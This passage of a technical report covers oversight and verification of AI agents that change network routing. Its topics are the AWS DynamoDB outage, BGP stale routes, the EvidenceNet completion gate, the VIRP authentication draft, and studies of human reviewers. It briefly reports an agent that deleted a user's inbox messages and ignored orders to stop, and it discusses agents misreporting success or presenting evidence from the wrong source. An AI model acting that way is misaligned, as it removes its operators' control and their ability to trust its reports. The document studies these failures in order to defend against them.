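Everything so far assumes that nothing else changes the network in the meantime. On a large network, many automatic systems make changes at the same time, so a check that was correct at the start of a job may be wrong by the end. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began this way on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the outage and mentions no language model.

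DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, software looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the addresses of working equipment. AWS keeps these records current with two kinds of program. A Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the equipment to use. Three Enactors, in separate locations, each apply plans to the records. The failure took six steps:

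1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest plans everywhere and started a clean-up of old plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional record and overwrote the newer plan with its outdated one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
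5. The clean-up deleted the outdated plan because it was many generations old, although it was now in use. The record was left with no addresses at all.
6. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

Each program did what its designers intended. AWS ran three Enactors to survive the loss of any one, but the fault came from how they interacted, so adding more would not have helped.

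Rechecking the plan's age just before each write would have made the failure much less likely, but another program can still act between the check and the write. It is safer to make the write itself conditional, so that it replaces the current plan only if that plan is older than the one being written. AWS promised to fix the flaw but did not say how. For the route filter, the installation command could include the version number of the configuration that the gate examined. If another team had changed router C since then, the router's management system would reject the command, and the gate would have to run again.

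AWS repaired the DNS records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its links to many of them and tried to renew them all. The attempts took so long that they expired before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established recovery procedure, so they slowed incoming work and selectively restarted parts of the system. Microsoft's servers had a similar problem a year later, when waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. A rollback plan therefore needs to cover how load will return as well as how to restore the old configuration.

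Automatic failover, a safeguard, then added to the damage at AWS. Health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment seemed to fail. Failover took some of it out of service until engineers switched failover off. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads connections across servers, can remove when health checks fail. It also turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could repair them. This prevented a repeat, but it also stopped the automation that adds new capacity to the records and removes failed equipment from them.

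### Withdrawing a decision when its assumptions fail

Version numbers protect a single configuration, but they don't help when two controllers change different settings that affect the same service. O-RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets several control programs share radio equipment. Its existing defenses against such conflicts mostly follow fixed rules. They may block one of the conflicting actions or reverse a change after performance has dropped, according to Belter and Głąbowski.

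Their proposal, from September 2026, is to catch such conflicts earlier by storing the reasons for a decision along with it. They write a decision as

d = (a, α, δ)

where a is the action, α the assumptions that must hold for it to be acceptable, and δ the resources and other controllers it depends on. A decision is valid at a given time only if the network still satisfies α and nothing in δ has changed too much. A separate layer of software watches for changes and can accept, modify, delay, reject or roll back each action.

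In one example, an energy-saving program decides to switch off a radio carrier, a band of frequencies that serves phones, because traffic is low. Before it acts, another program predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The first decision was sensible when the program made it, but the assumption of low traffic no longer holds. Service has priority over energy saving, so the software reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

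The decision to install the route filter on router C could come with three assumptions: the customer holds the block, C's configuration is the one the gate examined, and no other team has an open change on C. If another team starts replacing C at 14:15, the third assumption fails and the software cancels the installation due at 14:20. The filters on A and B can stay because their assumptions still hold.

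Listing the assumptions is the hard part, because a language model's account of what its decision depended on is unreliable. Belter and Głąbowski would take assumptions from the operator's policies, the state of the network when the agent decided, partial explanations of the model, and its past record. Where the list may be incomplete, they would treat any relevant change in the network as a reason to reconsider. This is cautious, but relevant changes are constant on a busy network, so the agent might rarely finish a job.

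Checks must also be fast. O-RAN's faster control programs work on cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and a check has to fit in the time that the decision and its execution don't use. Checks of simple conditions could fit, judging by AgentSpec's 3 milliseconds. Comparing every controller with every other takes longer, since 20 controllers form 190 pairs. Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only those that share resources and running deeper analysis in the background.

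Nobody has tested the proposal. Belter and Głąbowski offer an initial design and a formal model, and leave measurements of its speed and effectiveness to future work. It also doesn't remove the flaw that brought down DynamoDB, because an assumption can become false just after the software checks it. Operators can already use the simplest parts by making each write conditional on the configuration version and using the change calendar to lock a router while one team works on it.

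## Confirming that a change had the intended effect

When a router accepts a command, the operator learns that the command was valid and is now in the configuration. But whether it has the intended effect on the network also depends on other equipment, some of which belongs to other companies.

Suppose the "le 32" line reached router A before anyone noticed, and A announced both /25 halves of the customer's block to the provider. The agent then corrects the line. A accepts the command, and its configuration now matches the filter the engineer approved. But the provider still has the two /25 routes. Because routers prefer longer prefixes, the provider keeps sending all the customer's traffic to A and ignores the /24 from B and C. The agent would therefore be wrong to report success because A accepted the command.

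### How an old route outlives a correct filter

APNIC Labs' *BGP Zombies at NANOG 93* explains that a BGP session in a steady state carries only changes. Each router must store the routes it has already received, so the provider keeps the /25 routes until A withdraws them or the session ends.

A may never send the withdrawal. According to the equipment maker Fortinet, a changed policy on its FortiGate firewalls applies the next time the device sends or receives a prefix, but not to prefixes it has already sent. In a stable network, the device may not send or receive a prefix again for a long time, so someone has to trigger an update. A hard reset closes the session and interrupts traffic, while a soft reset keeps the session open and makes the router go through its table again, sending or withdrawing routes under the new policy. According to Graphiant's *BGP Soft Reset*, that company's routers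 do a soft reset automatically after any policy change that needs it. *ArubaCX* (2025) describes a platform on which a soft reset did nothing.

The provider's router may also fail to process a withdrawal that A did send. Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies*, measured how often withdrawn routes survive somewhere on the internet. Over 18 days, they announced a different test prefix every 15 minutes, withdrew it 15 minutes later, and looked for it in the tables of about 670 routers. After 90 minutes, 6.6% of the prefixes were still in at least one table, and after three hours about 2% were. One prefix disappeared and came back twice over 8.5 months. The chance that one particular provider misses one withdrawal is much smaller, because these figures count a failure anywhere along the paths to about 670 routers. The test covered only IPv6.

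To locate the problem, the operator has to compare readings from different places. Many providers offer a looking glass, a public page that shows the routes one of their routers holds.

| A's filter permits | A's list of routes sent | Provider's table | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the /24 | The /24 and both halves | The /24 and both halves | A has not applied the filter to routes it had already sent | Soft reset on A |
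| Only the /24 | The /24 | The /24 and both halves | The withdrawal is late or lost | Wait, then reset A's session or call the provider |
| Only the /24 | Nothing | Nothing from A | A's own table lacks the block | Find out why |
| Only the /24 | The /24 | The /24 | No fault in the routes | Test real traffic |

In the second row, the filter is correct even though the leak continues. Chariton (2026) warns in *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* that a stuck route can make a legitimate change look ineffective. An agent that sees only the leak might rewrite the correct filter or start changing B and C. Rolling back would be worse, since it would restore the "le 32" line.

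The timing of the readings matters too. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) found that withdrawals consistently disrupted traffic inside a network for longer than the other routing changes it measured, so a wait that suits new announcements may be too short for withdrawals. Reading the provider's table repeatedly until it has stayed correct for a few minutes is better than a fixed wait, with a deadline after which an engineer takes over. Another reading some hours later is worthwhile because Xygkou and colleagues saw some routers drop a prefix within 150 minutes, then learn it again from a neighbor 20 minutes later.

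The operator should require only a result that someone can confirm. Nobody can confirm that every network has dropped the /25s, because even Chariton's group, which runs one of the larger monitoring systems, directly sees only about 1,500 networks, or roughly 1% of the total. The provider's looking glass may also be misleading. In one case, a stuck route inside a very large provider affected only about 5% of the networks downstream. For this change, the operator could reasonably require that the provider's routers connected to A, B and C hold the /24 and no more-specific routes inside the block.

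### Monitoring the service after the change

A service can be broken even when its routes are correct, for example because the customer's own link has failed. *RFC 9417*, published in 2023 by Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues, starts from the point that an applied configuration does not imply a working service. This informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes an architecture. *RFC 9418*, also by Claise, Quilbeuf and colleagues, is on the standards track and defines the architecture's data format.

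The architecture represents each service as a graph of the things it depends on. For the route filter, the service at the top is "the customer is reachable through the provider". It depends on the three BGP sessions, which depend on interfaces, which depend on routers. Monitoring software gives each part a health score from 0 (broken) to 100 (working as expected) and lists symptoms that explain any lower score. A score of −1 means the software couldn't compute one, perhaps because a measurement was missing, so a router that sends no data isn't counted as either healthy or broken.

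The graph also shows which customers a fault affects. If router B fails, the software can find every service that depends on it. The service is degraded but not down, because the customer can still use A and C. The dependencies change over time, so each graph has a version number. All the equipment needs synchronized clocks so that the software can match a symptom to the right version.

The software can infer a service's purpose from the device configuration, which needs care when an agent makes the changes. If the agent has written "le 32", the inferred goal could include the /25 halves, and the service would look healthy. The architecture also accepts a declared intent, which is safer here if it comes from the operator.

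The other feature is the maintenance flag, which operators can set on a device to avoid a flood of expected alarms. The software then reports only "Under Maintenance" for that device and the parts that fully depend on it. If the operator flags A during the installation, the software will hide the symptoms that the staged rollout is supposed to detect, so the rollout's triggers have to use direct readings from the router.

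### How EvidenceNet decides that a change is complete

Even with continuous monitoring, something must decide when the agent may report that it has finished. That report can cause a service to be activated, a backup path to be removed or the next change to start. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, published in September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Qiu present EvidenceNet, software that makes this decision when several agents each control part of a network. The agents plan and configure but cannot declare their own success.

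The process begins with a list of required observations, called the completion contract. Unlike the contract that limits the agent's authority, it specifies what must be visible after the change. Each entry names the place to observe, the exact query, a test that software applies to the output, and a rule for how current the reading must be. For the route filter, the list could have five entries:

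| Property | Required observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All three routers announce the block and nothing else | List of routes sent to the provider: exactly 203.0.113.0/24 | A, B and C, one reading each |
| The provider holds the right routes | The /24 from all three routers, and nothing longer inside the block | The provider |
| Traffic arrives | A test connection to the customer succeeds | A machine outside the operator's network |

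EvidenceNet lets only the component responsible for a source collect readings from it. The component for router B can't supply a reading of router C, and it rejects any supposed read command that would change a router. The provider is a separate company, so it would have to supply its own reading.

Software called the evidence broker then saves each result in a record with the request, the router, the command, the full output, the time and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the output. The broker takes these details from the operation itself, and nothing an agent writes can create or change a record.

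A counter shows which readings are out of date. Each successful configuration command raises it by one, and each record includes the counter's value when the reading was taken. Suppose the counter is at 40 before the rollout. Installing the filter on A raises it to 41, on B to 42 and on C to 43. The reading of A at 41 was used to decide whether to continue to B, but it can't support the final decision because the later changes might have affected A. All five final readings must have the counter value 43.

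This rule is too strict to work on a large network. Verizon's 70 million automatic changes in 2025 averaged about two per second. If one counter covered that whole network, every reading would expire before the software collected the next one. Zhang, Huang and Qiu suggest giving separate version numbers to the resources each reading depends on, so that a change elsewhere wouldn't make it expire. But that requires knowing every indirect effect of a change, and they haven't tested it. The counter also misses changes made outside EvidenceNet, such as those an engineer makes by logging in to C directly.

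Finally, EvidenceNet applies its admission rule. In slightly simplified notation, with ∧ meaning "and", it is

admit = C ∧ X ∧ V ∧ (B ∧ F ∧ Q ∧ S, for every observation)

C means that every required record exists, and X means that the records agree with one another where the contract requires it. For each observation, B means that the record is the one the broker issued for that request, F means that it is current, and Q means that the output passes its test. Ordinary software determines these five values. A language model provides the other two. V is its recommendation for or against the whole set, and S is its judgment, for each observation, of whether that observation supports the result.

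Since every condition has to hold, the model can block a completion but can't override a failed rule. Adding it therefore can't raise the false acceptance rate, though it can reject good changes. If it wrongly withheld support from 2% of good observations, and these errors were independent, it would block almost 10% of good changes that need five observations.

### Testing EvidenceNet

Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested the prototype on small emulated networks running real routing software, with one agent per router. Unless stated otherwise, the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

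To test whether observations after a change are worth collecting, the researchers recorded the commands from 45 agent runs on three routing tasks and replayed them on fresh copies of the networks. A separate evaluator, hidden from the agents, found that 32 runs produced the right network and 13 did not. EvidenceNet judged all 45 correctly. A baseline given only the commands and the routers' immediate replies rejected all 45, including the 32 that were correct.

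The baseline never received a reading taken after the change, so the comparison shows the value of checking the network after a change, but not the value of EvidenceNet's particular safeguards. The same team also wrote the completion contracts and the evaluator's tests, and contracts can match those tests more easily than they can match everything an operator wants.

The sample of failures is also small. By the same 95% bound as for clean trials, a perfect score on 13 independent failures is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 21%. These failures came from only three tasks, so they may not be independent, and the uncertainty is probably larger.

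Another experiment tested the controls on source and freshness. The researchers took one successful run from each of the three tasks and replayed it three times under each of five conditions. They compared EvidenceNet with a baseline that judged only the content of the readings.

| Evidence | Was the network right? | Accepted on content alone | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and current | Yes | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
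| From the wrong router | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Another record substituted | Yes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | No | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after the fault | No | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

EvidenceNet rejected all 27 sets of wrong-source, substituted or stale evidence. In 18 of those cases the network was fine, so rejecting the evidence was correct but didn't prevent a faulty network from passing. These rejections would still be useful in practice, because if an agent reads B twice and presents one reading as C's, the operator knows nothing about C. The nine stale cases are more serious, because in those the content-only baseline declared a broken network complete.

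A version of EvidenceNet without the language model made the same decisions, so the rules alone determined them. The zeros also follow from the design, because the gate compares labels that a trustworthy broker attached. They show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how well it would work against someone who could forge the labels.

The researchers then looked for a case in which the model does help. They took six good sets of evidence and made four faulty versions of each, with defects that the gate's rules didn't cover:

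- an outdated snapshot of the network
- output from a command that the contract didn't list
- a reading that a later reading contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw router output

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every set three times without labels showing which were faulty. Both accepted all 24 faulty sets, and neither model's verdict on any set changed between repeats. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six good ones.

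If the 24 sets were independent, each model's false acceptance rate for such defects would be at least 88%. The sets came from only six originals, so the real bound is lower, but the result is still poor. The checker's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the researchers wrote the checker for these four defects and it recognizes no others. Larger models might do much better than these two. Operators can still apply the result by turning each known defect into a rule and adding it to the gate.

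In the last experiment, which tested repair, the researchers planted one fault on one router: a wrong setting for a BGP neighbor, a wrongly attached route filter, or a wrong network type in OSPF, a routing protocol used inside networks. All nine runs failed without repair, but all nine succeeded when the agents received the failed observations and had one chance to fix the problem. Nine successes in nine runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, again assuming independent runs.

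Every repair sent configuration commands to all three routers, although only one was known to need them. Some commands may have repeated existing settings, so the number of actual changes is unclear. In the route-filter example, fixing B this way would also put the working connections through A and C at risk. Zhang, Huang and Qiu recommend diagnosing the failed observations first, then authorizing specific routers and operations, and inspecting the exact configuration changes before applying them. The operator can enforce this by treating a repair as a new change that needs its own approval, staged rollout and rollback plan.

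### Signed readings can still be false

EvidenceNet assumes that its own software is secure and that routers report honestly. Some designs try to rely less on these assumptions by signing readings. The reporter uses a private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the check succeeds, the data came from a holder of the private key and nobody has altered it since it was signed.

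A valid signature on A's list of routes would therefore prove who reported the list, but not that A sent only those routes. A's software might display the wrong list, or an attacker in control of A might make it report a false one. A genuine signed reply could also fail to show that the change worked. On the platform where a soft reset did nothing, the router could sign a record that it had accepted the command while the old routes remained.

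*VIRP* (Howard, 2026), a proposed protocol for authenticating what agents read from network devices, has the same limits. It gives agents no direct access to routers. A separate server collects each reading and authenticates it before passing it on. Howard states that this certifies only that the server obtained those bytes for that request, not that they reflect the device's true state. The August 2026 version is an individual internet draft and a work in progress. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one.

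VIRP authenticates each reading with a message authentication code rather than a private-key signature. The same secret key creates and checks the code, so anyone who can check a reading can also forge one. If the operator gave the provider the key so that it could check A's readings, the provider could also invent readings from A. An earlier version of the draft described a true signature on every reading, but the software never had one, and Howard withdrew the claim. Approvals do carry true signatures. The approver's private key stays off the collection server, so that server can't approve its own actions.

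Authentication can make an incomplete reading look reliable. Howard reports that the software had cut off an overlong response and then authenticated it as though it were complete, a fault he has since corrected. If the missing part of A's list contained a /25, the record would pass every authenticity check without showing the leak. The record also contains only a hash of the command, so if the operator loses the original request, nobody can show which command produced the output.

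VIRP rejects readings whose timestamps are more than 300 seconds off, and it uses sequence numbers to stop old readings from being resubmitted. An operator should use both a time limit and EvidenceNet's counter, because they catch different problems. A two-minute-old reading of A passes the time limit even if the agent changed A one minute ago, but the counter rejects it. The counter misses an engineer's direct change to A, but the time limit at least restricts how long a reading from before that change can be used.

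VIRP includes each log entry's hash in the next entry, so altering an entry breaks the chain. But someone can still cut off the most recent entries and present the rest as the whole log. Anyone with the chain's key can also rewrite it from the start. To detect either, the operator has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. Without that, the log can't support a claim such as "nobody approved this change".

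In a lab test, VIRP read 35 emulated routers in under three minutes without rejecting a genuine record. Nobody tried to fake a reading, so the test measured speed and continuity but not whether VIRP can detect fakes.

A second source that doesn't share the first one's faults gives better evidence that a reading is true. If A lists only the /24 and the provider's own table agrees, a display bug on A can't explain both. The completion contract above therefore includes the provider and an outside test connection. Signatures still help, because without them an agent or attacker could invent the second reading too.

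### Records that have to survive a failure

An operator who later investigates a change needs to know how the agent reached its conclusion. Provenance records link an output to the inputs and actions that produced it. Research on execution provenance traces how an agent's tool calls led to its answer, but Zhang, Huang and Qiu point out that this research doesn't address whether the readings came from every required place and are still valid. In the opening example, the agent's report of success would be wrong even if a perfect provenance record linked it to A's genuine acceptance of the command.

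Records are also useless if they vanish in the failure that they should explain. Erman and colleagues, who proposed the durable commit point, also set out which records must outlast a crash. They treat a missing record as a gap in assurance instead of a minor logging problem, because without it the operator may be unable to justify, reverse or safely finish the change. Adapted to the route filter, their list looks like this:

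| Phase | Records to keep | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Request, scope, policy version, result of the policy check | Whether the operator's policy allowed the change |
| Planning | Chosen draft, model version, age of the readings | Whether the agent used outdated information |
| Commit | Unique identifier tied to the draft and its approval | Whether the installed filter is the approved one |
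| Execution | Effect on each router, with confirmation | Which routers have changed |
| Fallback | Reason, remaining permissions, conditions for returning to normal | Whether a safeguard was off |
| Closure | Final outcome and any unfinished duties | Whether someone still has to act |

Suppose the server that runs the rollout crashes at 14:20, just as it sends the filter to C. After a restart, the log contains a commit entry for C but no record of the effect. C may or may not have the filter, so the software has to read C before doing anything else. If the software wrote the commit entry only after C replied, the log would not show that C might have changed. The entry must therefore reach durable storage before the command leaves the server. The storage should also be reachable when the operational network is down, since Facebook's engineers lost many of their diagnostic tools in the 2021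 outage.

Erman and colleagues would discard most rejected plans and the model's internal deliberation, and record more detail only when warning signs appear, such as repeated retries or stale data. If storage runs short, the software may drop optional detail but never the record of the authorization, commit, effect or final outcome.

This makes sense for a controller that acts every few seconds, but less so for the route filter. The agent's budget is 50,000 tokens per change, or about 200 kilobytes of text. At 20 changes a week, the complete text would be roughly 200 megabytes a year. Keeping all of it preserves the decisive step even if that step happened before any warning sign. It also lets an engineer remove a suspicious ticket comment and rerun the case, which requires the exact text the agent read. The main drawback is security, because the archive would describe the operator's network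 in detail and need strict access limits.

This proposal's validation plan would compare a full record, a fixed minimal record and the adaptive one on the same workload and the same planted failures. The adaptive record would fail if it grew nearly as large as the full one in normal operation, or if nobody could reconstruct an incident from it. The proposal does not cover deliberate fabrication or attacks on the storage, so an operator would need to add protections such as signatures and outside copies of the log's latest hash.

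Operators can try a small version of this test by stopping the rollout software at random moments on an emulated network and giving the surviving records to an engineer who didn't watch. The engineer should be able to tell from the records alone which routers have the new filter, which do not, and which still need to be checked.

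## Giving human operators oversight they can exercise

The route-filter contract requires an engineer to approve each change, and several of its stop rules and rollout triggers end with a call to an engineer. These safeguards work only if the engineer has the time, information and skill to make a good decision; otherwise, approval mostly delays the change and records who approved it.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

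| Mode | Time it takes | Information it needs | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each change | A few minutes per change, before it goes ahead | What the change will do and the evidence for it | Enough to have written the change |
| Supervise and stop | Constant attention while the agent works | The live state of the network and the agent's next step | Recognizing trouble early and taking over safely |
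| Set limits and review afterwards | Hours or days in advance, then regular audits | Complete traces and the results of many changes | Foreseeing hazards and spotting patterns |

For the route filter, approval means that an engineer reads the draft and its computed effects before the rollout starts at 14:00. An engineer who supervises the rollout instead watches the routers until 14:30. That can help with a problem that builds up slowly, but the contract allows only 60 seconds to undo a leak, so software has to undo it. An engineer who reviews the week's traces on Friday is too late to prevent that week's mistakes, but can use them to improve the next week's limits.

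Most current network assistants still leave the authority to act with engineers and the existing management systems, as Zhang and colleagues note.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people also need to assess an agent while it works, because reviewing its output doesn't reliably catch errors and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. This is difficult because of the speed at which agents work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review, and adding agents widens the gap. Reviewers start to trust the agents too much, tire of repeated requests, and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the output. This can continue for a long time before anything visibly fails.

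Operators must also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop button for the route-filter agent should therefore disable the account the agent uses to write to the routers, not just send the model a message.

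### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on an agent as much as its reliability justifies. Over-reliance means accepting its work when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or redoing its work when it is right.

Approving about the right share of an agent's proposals isn't enough for effective oversight. If 98% of the proposals are good and an engineer approves all of them, the engineer makes the right decision 98% of the time but catches no errors. The operator therefore has to measure both the share of bad proposals that engineers approve and the share of good ones they reject.

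Operators who rely too little on an agent can seem diligent. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. Some later found approaches they preferred, such as learning where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases. An engineer who rewrites every filter from scratch gets an independent check, but the agent then saves no work.

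The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the cases its designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. It also takes away the practice that prepares people for those cases. Suppose a team writes 20 route filters a week, or about 1,000 a year, and an agent takes over all but the strangest one each week. The team now writes about 50 a year and has to judge the agent's 950 with skills it practices less.

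### Experiments on people supervising agents

Recent experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which means it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

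Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. They saw their first-round results between rounds, so feedback and practice may both have helped. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. When they missed one and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The difference between skill levels fits Bainbridge's concern, because reviewing seems to depend on the skill that people lose when they stop doing the work. One of 12 people the researchers interviewed beforehand said their coding skills were already getting rusty, but the experiment didn't follow anyone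 long enough to measure such a loss.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time spent on the repair. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking. An operator who judges reviewers by how many buttons they press could therefore reward the wrong people. Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how confident they are, since participants gave higher thoroughness ratings to the tasks where they caught the defect.

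A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, an incident from a week earlier will do little to keep reviewers alert.

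Yan tested approval methods with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person for approval. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

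People asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the excessive ones and let 94% of the necessary ones go ahead. People who set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions, after adjustment. The rules themselves were rarely at fault, since a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

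An excessive action wasn't always a bad one. For example, most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. The participants were also supervising a simulated day that took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, whereas network engineers would know more and have more to lose. But the experiment shows a weakness that could easily appear in a network contract. A rule that ends in "ask an engineer" postpones the decision, and the result depends on how the engineer responds.

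*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied real work, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The title suggests that reviewers became less careful, but they may also have learned which code they could trust, or the agents may have improved. Telling these explanations apart would require checking how much of the approved code was wrong.

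### Working out the approval load

An operator can estimate whether its approval step is realistic. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose agents make 200 proposals a day that pass the gate, and an engineer needs three minutes for each:

200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

Reviewing 200 proposals a day would take longer than one person's shift, even without breaks. If 2% of the proposals are bad, a reviewer who catches 70% of those four still lets through an average of 1.2 a day, or more than 400 a year. This assumes that the reviewer is as careful in the tenth hour as in the first.

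The obvious remedy is to send only the riskiest proposals to a person. Let s be the share of bad proposals that the sorting sends to the reviewer, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. The number of bad changes that get through each day is then

4 × (1 − s × c)

| Arrangement | s | c | Review time per day | Bad changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, three minutes each | 100% | 70% | 10 hours | 1.2 |
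| Riskiest 40, three minutes each | 75% | 70% | 2 hours | 1.9 |
| Riskiest 40, six minutes each | 75% | 90% | 4 hours | 1.3 |
| Riskiest 40, six minutes each, better sorting | 95% | 90% | 4 hours | 0.6 |

Sorting saves time immediately, but it reduces errors only if s × c is more than 70%. With the sorting in the second row, more bad changes get through than before, because one of the four never reaches a person. The sorting may still be worthwhile if that change does little damage, so the operator should also compare the harm from the changes that get through.

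The table's third and fourth rows rest on the assumption that people catch more when they have fewer proposals to review and more time. Yan's experiment is a reason to test that assumption. The model that sorted actions sent participants only 10 of the 18, including all seven excessive ones, so s was 100%. Participants still blocked only 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when they had to approve every action.

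The operator also needs a way to find out what the sorting misses. An engineer could review a random eight of the 160 unflagged proposals each day, which takes 24 minutes. If one of the 160 is bad each day, the sample will include it about once every 20 days. That is too slow to protect the network, but over several months the samples would show roughly how many bad changes go unreviewed.

If the agent decides when to ask for help, the operator can test that decision separately. Bilal and colleagues suggest replaying 100 incidents, half of them with a necessary type of evidence removed. In their invented example, the agent stops in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and 6 of the 50 complete ones. The score is the difference between the two rates, 84% − 12% = 72 percentage points, so an agent that always or never stopped would score zero.

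### What the reviewer should see

Three minutes is enough only if the reviewer doesn't have to work out what the change does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect on the files, so the user had little basis for a decision. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

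A prompt that shows only the route-filter line has the same fault. An engineer in a hurry can easily read past "le 32", but is much less likely to miss two extra prefixes in a list of what the provider will receive. Bilal and colleagues recommend judging a system's usability by the things operators actually work with, including the differences between configurations, evidence trails, monitors and rollback plans. For the route filter, a complete review package could fit on one screen:

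| Part | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Difference | One new line in `TO-PROVIDER`, applied to outgoing announcements on A, B and C |
| Effect | The provider will receive 203.0.113.0/24 from all three routers and nothing else; it now receives nothing |
| Preconditions | The customer holds the block; nobody else has an open change on these routers; a saved configuration of each exists |
| Checks passed | The filter permits only the /24; the computed announcements match the request |
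| Not checked | Whether A can carry all the customer's traffic until B is ready |
| Rollout plan | A at 14:00, B at 14:10, C at 14:20; observation ends at 14:30 |
| Rollback triggers | Any other prefix goes out, the /24 is missing after two minutes, a session drops, or readings stop for 30 seconds |
| Evidence | Links to each configuration, table and register entry, with the time of the reading |

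Ordinary software should fill in as much of the description of a change as it can, because an agent that misunderstands its own change will also describe it wrongly. The agent's explanation can go at the end. The list of preconditions helps readers spot a missing step in an argument, which is the kind of flaw they notice least.

The "not checked" row matters because people treat a passed check as a sign that the work is finished. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the checks were incomplete and still missed most silent defects in the first round. For the route filter, the row directs the engineer to look up A's capacity. If the same item appears on every package, the operator should write a check for it.

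Some decisions need more than a yes or no, such as whether to restore all three routers when only C's session has dropped. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called GridOptions that presents power-grid operators with several options and the evidence for and against each. The idea is that people will use more of their own knowledge when they compare options than when they can only accept or reject one recommendation. Comparing options takes longer, though, so it suits a few difficult decisions better than 200 routine ones.

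### Warning a grid operator in time

A person who takes over from an agent needs enough warning to understand the problem, but people soon ignore an agent that warns constantly. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) presents a competition based on this conflict, with 100 participants. The team included researchers from RTE, France's transmission grid operator.

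The competitors' agents, which were not language models, operated a simulated grid in 24 week-long scenarios. They could reconfigure substations, switch lines and adjust the output of power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. If demand went unmet anywhere, the scenario ended as a failure.

An agent could also send the operator an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The organizers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 units. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that sent three alarms in a row had to wait about 16 hours to send another. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, ideally at 35 minutes. A later alarm left a person too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one was too vague to be useful.

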